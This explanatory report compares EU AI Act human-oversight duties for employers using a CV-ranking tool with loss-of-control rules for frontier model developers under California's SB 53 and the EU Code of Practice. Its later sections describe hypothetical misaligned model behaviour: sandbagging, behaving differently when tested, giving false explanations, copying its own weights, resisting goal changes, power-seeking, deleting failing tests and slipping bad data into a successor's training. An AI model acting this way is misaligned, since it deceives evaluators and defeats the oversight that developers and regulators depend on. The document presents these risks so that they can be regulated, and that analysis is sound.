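# Loss-of-control rules for frontier AI models and human oversight duties for those who deploy AI systems

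## Two kinds of duty to keep AI under control

Lawmakers have written two kinds of legal duty to keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Human oversight duties apply to organisations that use AI. For example, an employer whose software ranks job applicants must assign a competent recruiter to supervise it. Loss-of-control rules require companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess whether those models could escape human control.

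The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) contains both kinds of duty. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, so the employer's duty is already law but does not yet bind anyone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, contains only the rules for developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

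Lawmakers also had different harms in mind for each duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains the need for rules by pointing out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring process treated someone unfairly. For the most advanced models, the Commission lists different harms, including weapons development and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models".

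### Models, systems and the companies along the chain

An AI model is the trained program, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights during training, and they help determine how the program turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product someone builds around a model, including the interface, tools and permissions. Many systems can use the same model.

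The statutes use these words less neatly. Article 3 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but never "AI model" alone. California's SB 53 does define "artificial intelligence model". That definition, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), is very close to the EU's definition of a *system*. Both describe something machine-based, with a varying level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The overlap has little practical effect because California's duties concern a narrower category, frontier models.

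Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco trains a large language model. A software company in Munich pays for access to the model, adds a page for uploading CVs and a set of scoring instructions, and sells the result under its own brand as an applicant-ranking tool. A supermarket chain in Lyon subscribes to the tool, and one of its recruiters reviews the rankings.

Under California law, the laboratory becomes a **frontier developer** when it begins training the model, provided the model is large enough. Under EU law, it is the **provider** of a general-purpose AI model because it developed the model and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes downloads, cloud services and access through an API (a connection over which other companies' software sends requests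 to the model). The laboratory is a provider even though it is based in California.

The Munich firm is also a provider, but of an AI system, the ranking tool. Because it built that system on a model, it is a **downstream provider** too. Under Article 3, the San Francisco laboratory would also be a downstream provider if it sold a ranking tool built on its own model. The Commission does not treat every modification as creating a new model, so the Munich firm can adjust the model to some extent without becoming the provider of a new one.

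The supermarket chain is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A job applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a CV at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The recruiter has no separate role in the Act. The duty belongs to the employer, which fulfils it through the recruiter.

### Use on one side, computing power on the other

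The supermarket chain's oversight duty depends on what the tool is for. The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk either because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III or because it is a safety component in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

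Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The size of the underlying model hardly matters. A small program that ranks applicants can be high-risk, while a tool that only tidies up meeting notes normally isn't, even if it runs on the most capable model available.

The San Francisco laboratory's duties depend on how capable its model is and have nothing to do with recruitment. Lawmakers have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a rough stand-in for capability. The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the first, set out in Commission guidelines, a model is treated as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the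 AI Act* lists what every provider of such a model must produce: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

Heavier duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reflects this year's amendments, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must then notify the Commission, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. EU law addresses loss of control through the duty to assess these risks.

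The 10^25 threshold has fallen behind the legal definition it is based on. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises as the technology improves, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, and the Commission now says the threshold is under review.

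California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and SB 53 has no separate capability test. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 also classifies frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California's definition of that risk includes very large-scale harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

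The thresholds can give the same developer different duties in the EU and California. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside SB 53 entirely. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations faces the full set of EU duties but only the lighter Californian ones. The maker of a small CV-ranking program may have no duties under either place's rules on models, but EU law will still require its customers to supervise the program.

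California's figures may also change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, by 1 January 2027 and each year after, to recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

### How the EU came to have both, and what applies when

The AI Act began as a law about how AI is used. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risk. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The final text therefore regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of who has which duties under the law, likewise describes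 obligations that scale with both capabilities and deployment contexts.

The two parts stayed in separate chapters with separate starting dates, so legislators could later change one date without changing the other. They did so in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for recruitment and the other listed uses were due to start.

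| Date | What starts to apply | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models, including risk assessment for models with systemic risk | Model providers |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Frontier developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the EU model duties by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models | Model providers |
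| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties, including human oversight, for the uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers of systems |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I | Providers and deployers of systems |

In the EU, the loss-of-control rules became enforceable sixteen months before the earliest oversight duties are due to apply, although legislators started from the oversight duties in 2021 and added the loss-of-control rules late. As of December 2026, the AI Office can fine the San Francisco laboratory for failing to assess its model's systemic risks, but no authority can yet use the Act's oversight rules against the supermarket chain for leaving its ranking tool unsupervised.

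Until then, the supermarket chain's general duty concerns AI literacy. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has required providers and deployers of any AI system to see that their staff understand it. Article 4 originally obliged them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now have to take measures that support the development of literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

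Products and models already on the market get further relief. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes special rules for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) of the Act gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. This relief matters less as developers replace their older models.

The concession for high-risk systems could last much longer. If the Munich firm lawfully sells its ranking tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that tool only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), once one unit of a given type and model is on the market, the firm can sell further units without new obligations while the design stays the same. Because the exemption covers "operators", a term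 that includes deployers, the supermarket chain could use an unaltered tool into the 2030s without ever coming under the oversight duty. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### Why the oversight duties were late

Recitals 2 and 40 of the amending regulation give the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the arrangements for checking products before sale and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The legislators reasoned that starting on time would have raised compliance costs without good cause.

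Standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what adequate oversight looks like, and the regulator may disagree. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

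EN 18286, on quality management for providers, was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July 2026, although European Parliament Research dates its publication to October. The standard on human oversight is further behind. Its entry at DIN, the German standards institute, titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows a draft that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, two months after the oversight duties were originally due to begin. Even the final version will be aimed more at the Munich firm than at the supermarket chain, since DIN describes its main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

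Missing standards cannot be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models have none either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. For these models, the Commission relies on the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code drawn up by independent experts. The Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The code carries no presumption of conformity, but it gave model providers guidance on how to comply. Employers and the makers of recruitment tools had no equivalent for the high-risk rules.

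The delay was also political. The Omnibus is part of a wider Commission programme to simplify EU law, and Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) quoted critics who saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". Others thought the change too timid. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the requirements but leave them largely intact. That seems right for the oversight duties, since the Omnibus changes when they begin but not what they require.

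The Commission originally proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months and starting them once it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, for legal certainty. The recruitment rules will therefore start on 2 December 2027 even if the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

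## Human oversight of a recruitment system under the EU AI Act

The supermarket chain in Lyon advertises ten jobs in a new store and receives 600 applications. The Munich firm's tool uses each CV to score the applicant out of 100, then ranks the list. One recruiter decides whom to interview. Annex III of the AI Act covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people. Scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

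Two articles cover the recruiter's supervision of the tool, and both will apply from 2 December 2027. Article 14, "Human oversight", is a design requirement that the Munich firm has to meet before selling the tool, although the firm may leave some of the measures for the chain to carry out. People often describe the article as a duty on the organisation that uses the AI, which is only partly right. The chain's own duties are in Article 26.

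### What the Munich firm must design

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text of the article, which first requires that the system be designed so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Natural persons are human beings, so having a second program check the first would not be enough. A test before sale or a yearly audit would not be enough either, because people must be able to oversee the system throughout its use. The recruiter needs a screen that shows what the tool is doing with the 600 applications while there is still time to change the result. The Act does not define "effectively", which causes much of the uncertainty about Article 14.

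Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In recruitment, the main concern is fundamental rights. For example, the tool might mark applicants down for career gaps, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The firm has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It should expect busy recruiters to sometimes reject everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs, even if the instructions forbid it. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the firm has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on training data and accuracy. The firm must still meet those requirements even though a recruiter will look at the results.

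Article 14(3) sets only a general standard for how much oversight is enough. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The firm can build measures into the tool where technically feasible, such as blocking rejection emails until the recruiter confirms them. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the chain to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of low-ranked CVs each week. In either case, the firm must identify the measures before the tool goes on sale, so the chain does not have to devise its own oversight scheme but depends on how well the firm has thought one through.

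Article 14(4) lists what the tool must enable the recruiter to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (a) covers understanding the tool's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, including detecting anomalies and unexpected performance. If the firm tested the tool mainly on German and English CVs, the recruiter in Lyon needs to know that it may misjudge French vocational diplomas. The recruiter also needs a way to notice if, for example, scores for bakery jobs fall sharply after an update.

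Under point (b), the recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept every ranking. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a statute on automated decisions, goes further and addresses how the reviewer behaves. It defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who, among other things, "does not default to the system output".

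Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 71 might measure how closely a CV matches the job advertisement, but a recruiter could easily read it as a 71% chance that the applicant will do well in the job. The firm has to explain the score well enough to prevent that mistake.

Under point (d), the recruiter must be able to ignore, override or reverse the tool's output, or decide not to use the tool in a particular case. For example, the recruiter can interview the applicant ranked 412th, or fill a vacancy for a night-shift manager by reading the CVs without the tool. Under point (e), the recruiter must also be able to stop the system. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so one person can be enough for recruitment.

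### What the supermarket chain must do

The first duty of deployers on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the tool according to its instructions. If the instructions cover only shop-floor jobs, the chain should not use the tool to choose regional directors. If the firm has left an oversight measure to the chain, such as the weekly sample of low-ranked CVs, the chain has to carry it out. Article 26(3) lets the chain decide how to organise its own staff and resources for this purpose.

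The chain must then assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A trainee who understands the tool but needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking lacks authority. An experienced recruiter with an hour to review 600 applications has the authority but arguably not the support. The Munich firm may provide an override button, but it cannot stop the chain from undermining that safeguard by criticising recruiters who use it. The Act does not specify a qualification, a number of training hours or a maximum caseload, so the chain will have to justify its own choices.

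If the chain controls data that goes into the tool, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The chain doesn't control what applicants write in their CVs. But if the tool also let it upload profiles of its best current employees as a model for new ones, the chain would be responsible for which profiles it chose. Profiles drawn only from young men in the Lyon warehouse, for example, would be a poor guide to hiring cashiers.

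The chain keeps monitoring the tool for as long as it uses it, on the basis of the firm's instructions. Suppose a recruiter notices after four months that hardly anyone over 55 has reached the top 50 for any vacancy. If this gives the chain reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform both the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems) and either the firm or the distributor. It does not need proof of discrimination first. If the harm is serious enough, a separate duty to report the incident applies.

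The weak point is noticing the pattern, because Article 26 does not itself require employers to compare scores by age, sex or ethnic origin. If the Munich firm's instructions do not mention such comparisons either, a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time may never see a difference that would be obvious across a thousand applications.

The chain must keep any logs the tool automatically generates that are under the chain's control. It must keep them for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the Munich firm's servers, the contract should specify who keeps the logs and how the chain can access them. Six months is short for recruitment, because an applicant who learns in the eighth month that the tool scored her unfairly may find that the chain has deleted the evidence, unless the tool's purpose justified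 a longer period.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer has to inform workers' representatives and the workers the system will affect. This duty covers a cashier who applies for promotion through the tool, but not an outside applicant, who is not yet a worker. Article 26(11) covers both, because it requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. The chain therefore has to tell all 600 applicants about the tool, but Article 26(11) does not give them a right to refuse it.

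If data protection law requires the chain to carry out an impact assessment, the chain must use the information that the firm supplies about the tool. It must also cooperate with the authorities when they take action over the tool. A town council that bought the same tool would also have to check that it was in the EU database, and could not use it if it was not.

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. The employer would pay the fine, not the recruiter. The same article covers the Munich firm if it fails in its duties as a provider, but for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If the firm's turnover is €8 million, its maximum fine is €240,000.

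### What official guidance adds

The most detailed official guidance so far on Article 14 is a non-binding guide that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published in December 2025. It is based on a pilot in which companies and experts worked through the Act's requirements together. Its two worked examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive. The second is close to recruitment because the software makes a proposal about a person and an official decides.

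AESIA divides each practical measure between the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it:

| Measure | Provider (the Munich firm) | Deployer (the supermarket chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring screen | Builds it and writes the manual | Uses it while the system runs |
| Deliberate errors to test staff | Builds this mode and restricts it to test environments | Runs the tests before launch and during training |
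| Level of human involvement | Builds the mechanisms for each level | Chooses a level and documents the choice |
| Governance procedures | Supplies guidance for the period of use | Adapts them to its own organisation |

The deliberate errors are a practical way to counter automation bias. In a training session, the tool might put someone without a forklift licence at the top of the list for a forklift job, and the chain would see whether the recruiter objected. AESIA wants this mode kept out of live use, where a planted error could lead to a real hiring error. The restriction makes sense, but recruiters who know they are in a training session may read more carefully than usual, which limits what the chain can learn from the test.

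To help people interpret results, AESIA suggests explanations in language that suits each reader, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the outcome. For example, a recruiter might learn that one more year of retail experience would have raised an applicant's score from 71 to 80. AESIA also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the responsible person's final decision. The chain could use these records to work out how often its recruiters depart from the ranking. If one recruiter never did so in 600 cases, the chain would have good reason to ask whether that person was overseeing the tool at all.

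AESIA's advice on the level of human involvement would have the greatest effect on employers. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts and a person can reverse the result later. AESIA accepts that a person often can't approve every action when there are very many. It still usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, and does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In its public-aid example, an official can go through the applications one by one.

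For the supermarket chain, this would mean looking at all 600 applications. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours, much of the work the chain bought the tool to avoid. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 makes a real decision about those people, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 550. Article 14 does not expressly require a person to review every rejection, and its proportionality test could allow other arrangements, such as reading every CV near the cut-off and a random sample from further down. AESIA's reading is more cautious and protects the applicants who have most to lose from a bad score. Whether the Act requires this approach will remain uncertain at least until authorities can enforce the oversight duties.

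A harmonised standard could settle some of these questions. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA wrote its guide as a stopgap while the standard was being developed, and the standard was still a draft in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on applying the Act were also still in development when the law firm Cobalt described this year's amendments. AESIA has promised to update its guide to reflect them.

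### What nobody has to check

The Munich firm built its tool on the San Francisco laboratory's model. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require the firm, the chain or the recruiter to examine whether that model has aims of its own or behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. Article 14(4)(a) refers to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which a supervisor might notice in the tool's results. A cautious provider could still include the model's own tendencies in its risk assessment.

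AESIA's guidance has the same emphasis. Its deliberate errors test whether the recruiter is paying attention, but it has no matching test of whether the model behaves consistently. AESIA also expects deployers to run acceptance tests before using a system. If the tool ranks a set of trial CVs fairly, the chain will take this as evidence that it will rank real ones fairly too. That inference fails if the model can detect the trial and behaves differently in real use. Monitoring might still reveal that the real scores look wrong, and the chain would then have to suspend the tool whatever the cause. However, it would not have to find out why the tests had missed the problem.

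Explanations raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the system's explanation is that an applicant lost points for lacking customer-service experience. Point (c) helps only if this was the real reason. If the model produced a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how it scored the applicant, the recruiter could follow every instruction and still misunderstand the result.

The omission is easy to defend for a tool that only ranks CVs, because the tool can't contact applicants or change its own permissions, and the recruiter can ignore its rankings. Bad data and careless use are much more likely to harm applicants than a model with hidden aims. The EU addresses the model's own behaviour in separate rules for models with systemic risk, which apply to the laboratory that develops the model.

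### Deployer duties in Colorado and South Korea

Employers have lighter duties in Colorado and South Korea. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect, and the replacement drops the earlier law's extensive risk-management and impact-assessment requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the new statute, employers must give notice that they use the technology, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and keep records for three years. They must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" if a rejected applicant asks for it, so a person may become involved only after the rejection. As of 20 November, the statute was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The implementing rules were an interim draft in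 late October, when Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind the attorney general. Before the legislature passed the replacement, a federal court had also ruled on enforcement in a case involving the AI company xAI, which had requested an injunction. The attorney general may not enforce the 2024 law or any replacement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its "high-impact" uses include hiring decisions, according to Anguk Law Offices, and AI operators must provide human management and supervision for such uses, according to Chambers and Partners. But under the draft implementing decree, companies that use AI to hire counted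 as "users" without legal duties, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The government is also generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. In November, 김 (2026) reported criticism in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the law still leaves unclear who has which duties.

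## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

In the EU, the San Francisco laboratory that developed the model behind the Lyon supermarket chain's ranking tool is responsible for checking whether people could lose control of the model. Article 55 requires the laboratory to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to guard against cyberattack.

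None of the four duties mentions control, so whether they cover its loss depends on the meaning of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines it in three parts. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from the laboratory to the Munich firm and then to its customers. A model that escaped its developer's control could meet all three conditions, but a provider could dispute each of them.

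Recital 110 leaves less room for dispute. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, and this one lists the risks that international approaches have so far identified. The list, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means a model pursues what people want it to. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

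The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out ten commitments, each broken down into more specific measures. Nine experts, including Samwald and Bengio, wrote the chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### The definition and its eight sources of risk

Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model means getting it to do what people ask, and modifying it means retraining or correcting it. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough to meet the definition. The word "reliably" makes the standard fairly demanding, since a model that obeys only nineteen out of twenty stop commands cannot be reliably shut down.

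The definition then lists eight possible sources of the risk. The Code defines deception in its glossary and illustrates self-reasoning elsewhere in the appendix. For the other six, the table gives the usual meaning in the field. All the examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Source of risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people wanted | Told to make failing software tests pass, it deletes the tests |
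| Self-reasoning | It can reason about itself, how it works and its surroundings | It works out from the file names that it is in a test |
| Deception | Its behaviour systematically gives people false beliefs | It does badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills |
| Self-replication | It makes working copies of itself | It copies its weights to a rented server, so stopping the original is no longer enough |
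| Self-improvement | It increases its own abilities | It rewrites its training code, and earlier test results no longer describe it |
| Resistance to goal modification | It acts to keep its aims when developers try to change them | It behaves as its trainers want only until training ends |
| Power-seeking | It gathers more access or resources than its task needs | While fixing one bug, it makes itself an administrator of the whole network |
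| Autonomous AI development | It creates or improves other AI without people directing the work | It trains a successor with a flaw that nobody has looked for |

None of the eight amounts to loss of control on its own. For example, a laboratory is still in control if it asks a model to improve some training code, reads the changes and can undo them.

The glossary defines deception by its effect on people, so a laboratory does not have to decide whether a model can intend anything. A model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, giving testers a false impression of it, meets the definition. Article 14 has no equivalent definition.

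### What a model can do, what it tends to do and what surrounds it

The Code sorts sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are features of its configuration and surroundings, such as the tools it can use, that affect how much harm it could cause.

Suppose the laboratory worries that a model might copy its own weights to an outside server. Researchers test the capability by telling the model to do this in a simulated network and seeing whether it succeeds. They test the propensity by giving it ordinary work, perhaps with a memo saying that a newer model will replace it, and seeing whether it tries to copy itself. Affordances are easier to check because the laboratory can look up whether the model has internet access and which passwords it can reach.

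Propensities are the hardest to establish. If a model fails to copy itself despite researchers' best efforts to make it do so, it probably lacks the skill, unless it is deliberately underperforming. But a model may never try to copy itself in a thousand tests because it recognises that it is being tested. The laboratory therefore has reason to restrict what the model can access, whatever the tests show about its propensities.

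The Code lists "level of human oversight" among the affordances, next to access to tools and computing power. Under Article 14, the recruiter's supervision is a safeguard in its own right, but for the laboratory, supervision is one of many circumstances that affect how dangerous a capable model is. The laboratory also has to consider whether the model could evade supervision.

### Preparing to release a new model

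Suppose the laboratory plans to release a new model in the EU on 1 June 2027. On 1 February it learns that the training run will pass 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 February. According to the European Commission, the laboratory can use this notification to argue that the model does not match the most advanced models and should be exempt from the systemic-risk duties. Assume it makes no such argument and has signed the Code.

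**Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1).** The framework is the laboratory's general plan for managing systemic risk across its models. Management must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so the deadline here is 15 March. The laboratory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For loss of control, the framework must set out risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined in advance, and describe the precautions each tier would require. The laboratory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. For example, if its current models can do a week of AI research unaided and the next tier begins at a month, the AI Office can see in the framework when the laboratory expects to have a model that can do a month.

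The framework must also identify points during development at which the laboratory will run quick, often automated tests on the model, for example after each doubling of training compute. These tests help guard against loss of control because a model could become dangerous to its developer before any customer has used it.

Commitment 2 of the Code requires signatories to identify many kinds of systemic risk, including four that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A signatory must therefore assess loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched. It must also write scenarios. For example, a model might use its access as a coding assistant to copy its weights, or it might help prepare training data for its successor and slip in examples that weaken the successor's safety training.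 The signatory decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided the number and level of detail are appropriate.

**Risk analysis (Commitment 3).** The laboratory next gathers general evidence, such as past incidents and forecasts, and works out the steps by which each scenario could happen. It tests the model and estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a qualitative score such as "moderate". Many estimates for loss of control will probably be qualitative because there are no long accident records to draw on.

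The testing requirements are much more specific, and several address the possibility that a model may distort its own test results. The laboratory must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It must also show that the results fairly reflect how the model behaves in real use, for example by documenting how the test environment differs. Testers need adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

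**External evaluation.** Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for loss of control. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the laboratory. One of the Code's two exceptions applies if the laboratory searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable. The laboratory must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

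The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not create a materially different risk scenario. The laboratory must also not know of any difference in propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but the laboratory's most capable model to date normally would not.

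**The acceptance decision (Commitment 4).** Each tier for loss of control must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The laboratory may also include propensities when it defines the tiers. It could use a different kind of criterion instead of tiers for some other systemic risks, but not for the four specified risks, which include loss of control.

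Suppose the laboratory's second tier begins when a model succeeds in 10% of attempts to copy its weights out of a simulated server, and the new model succeeds in 6%. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for imperfect tests, later improvements and safeguards that stop working. If better tools could plausibly double the success rate to 12%, the laboratory should treat the tier as reached and apply the precautions its framework prescribes.

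The laboratory may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the release as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. On paper this is the strongest obligation in the Code, since it can keep a finished product off the market, but the laboratory itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

For **safety mitigations (Commitment 5)**, the Code gives examples and lets the laboratory choose. The laboratory could remove training data that might teach the model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning, monitor the model's outputs, or give access first to a small group of vetted users. Another example is defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards. The mitigations must withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get around a model's restrictions.

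**Security mitigations (Commitment 6).** The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider threat, alongside senior managers, disgruntled employees and spies. The laboratory must therefore guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model accesses its own weights or moves them out of secure storage. The measures include running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and checking training data for tampering. If the laboratory departs from a listed measure, it must achieve the same objective another way. These duties end once the laboratory publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Publication makes the earlier decision especially important for loss of control, because the laboratory cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

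**Model Report (Commitment 7).** The AI Office must have access to the laboratory's report on this model by 1 June. If the AI Office considers the laboratory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains why the laboratory is going ahead. For loss of control, the full report must contain:

- the reasons why the laboratory considers the risk acceptable, including its safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
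- all test results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risk with and without the safeguards;
- the limits of those safeguards, for example if training a model on examples of bad behaviour has made such behaviour harder to detect;
- how the laboratory uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

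The last item is directly relevant to autonomous AI development, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of seeing. The report must also describe changes that affect whether safeguards work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. The Code does not require the laboratory to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

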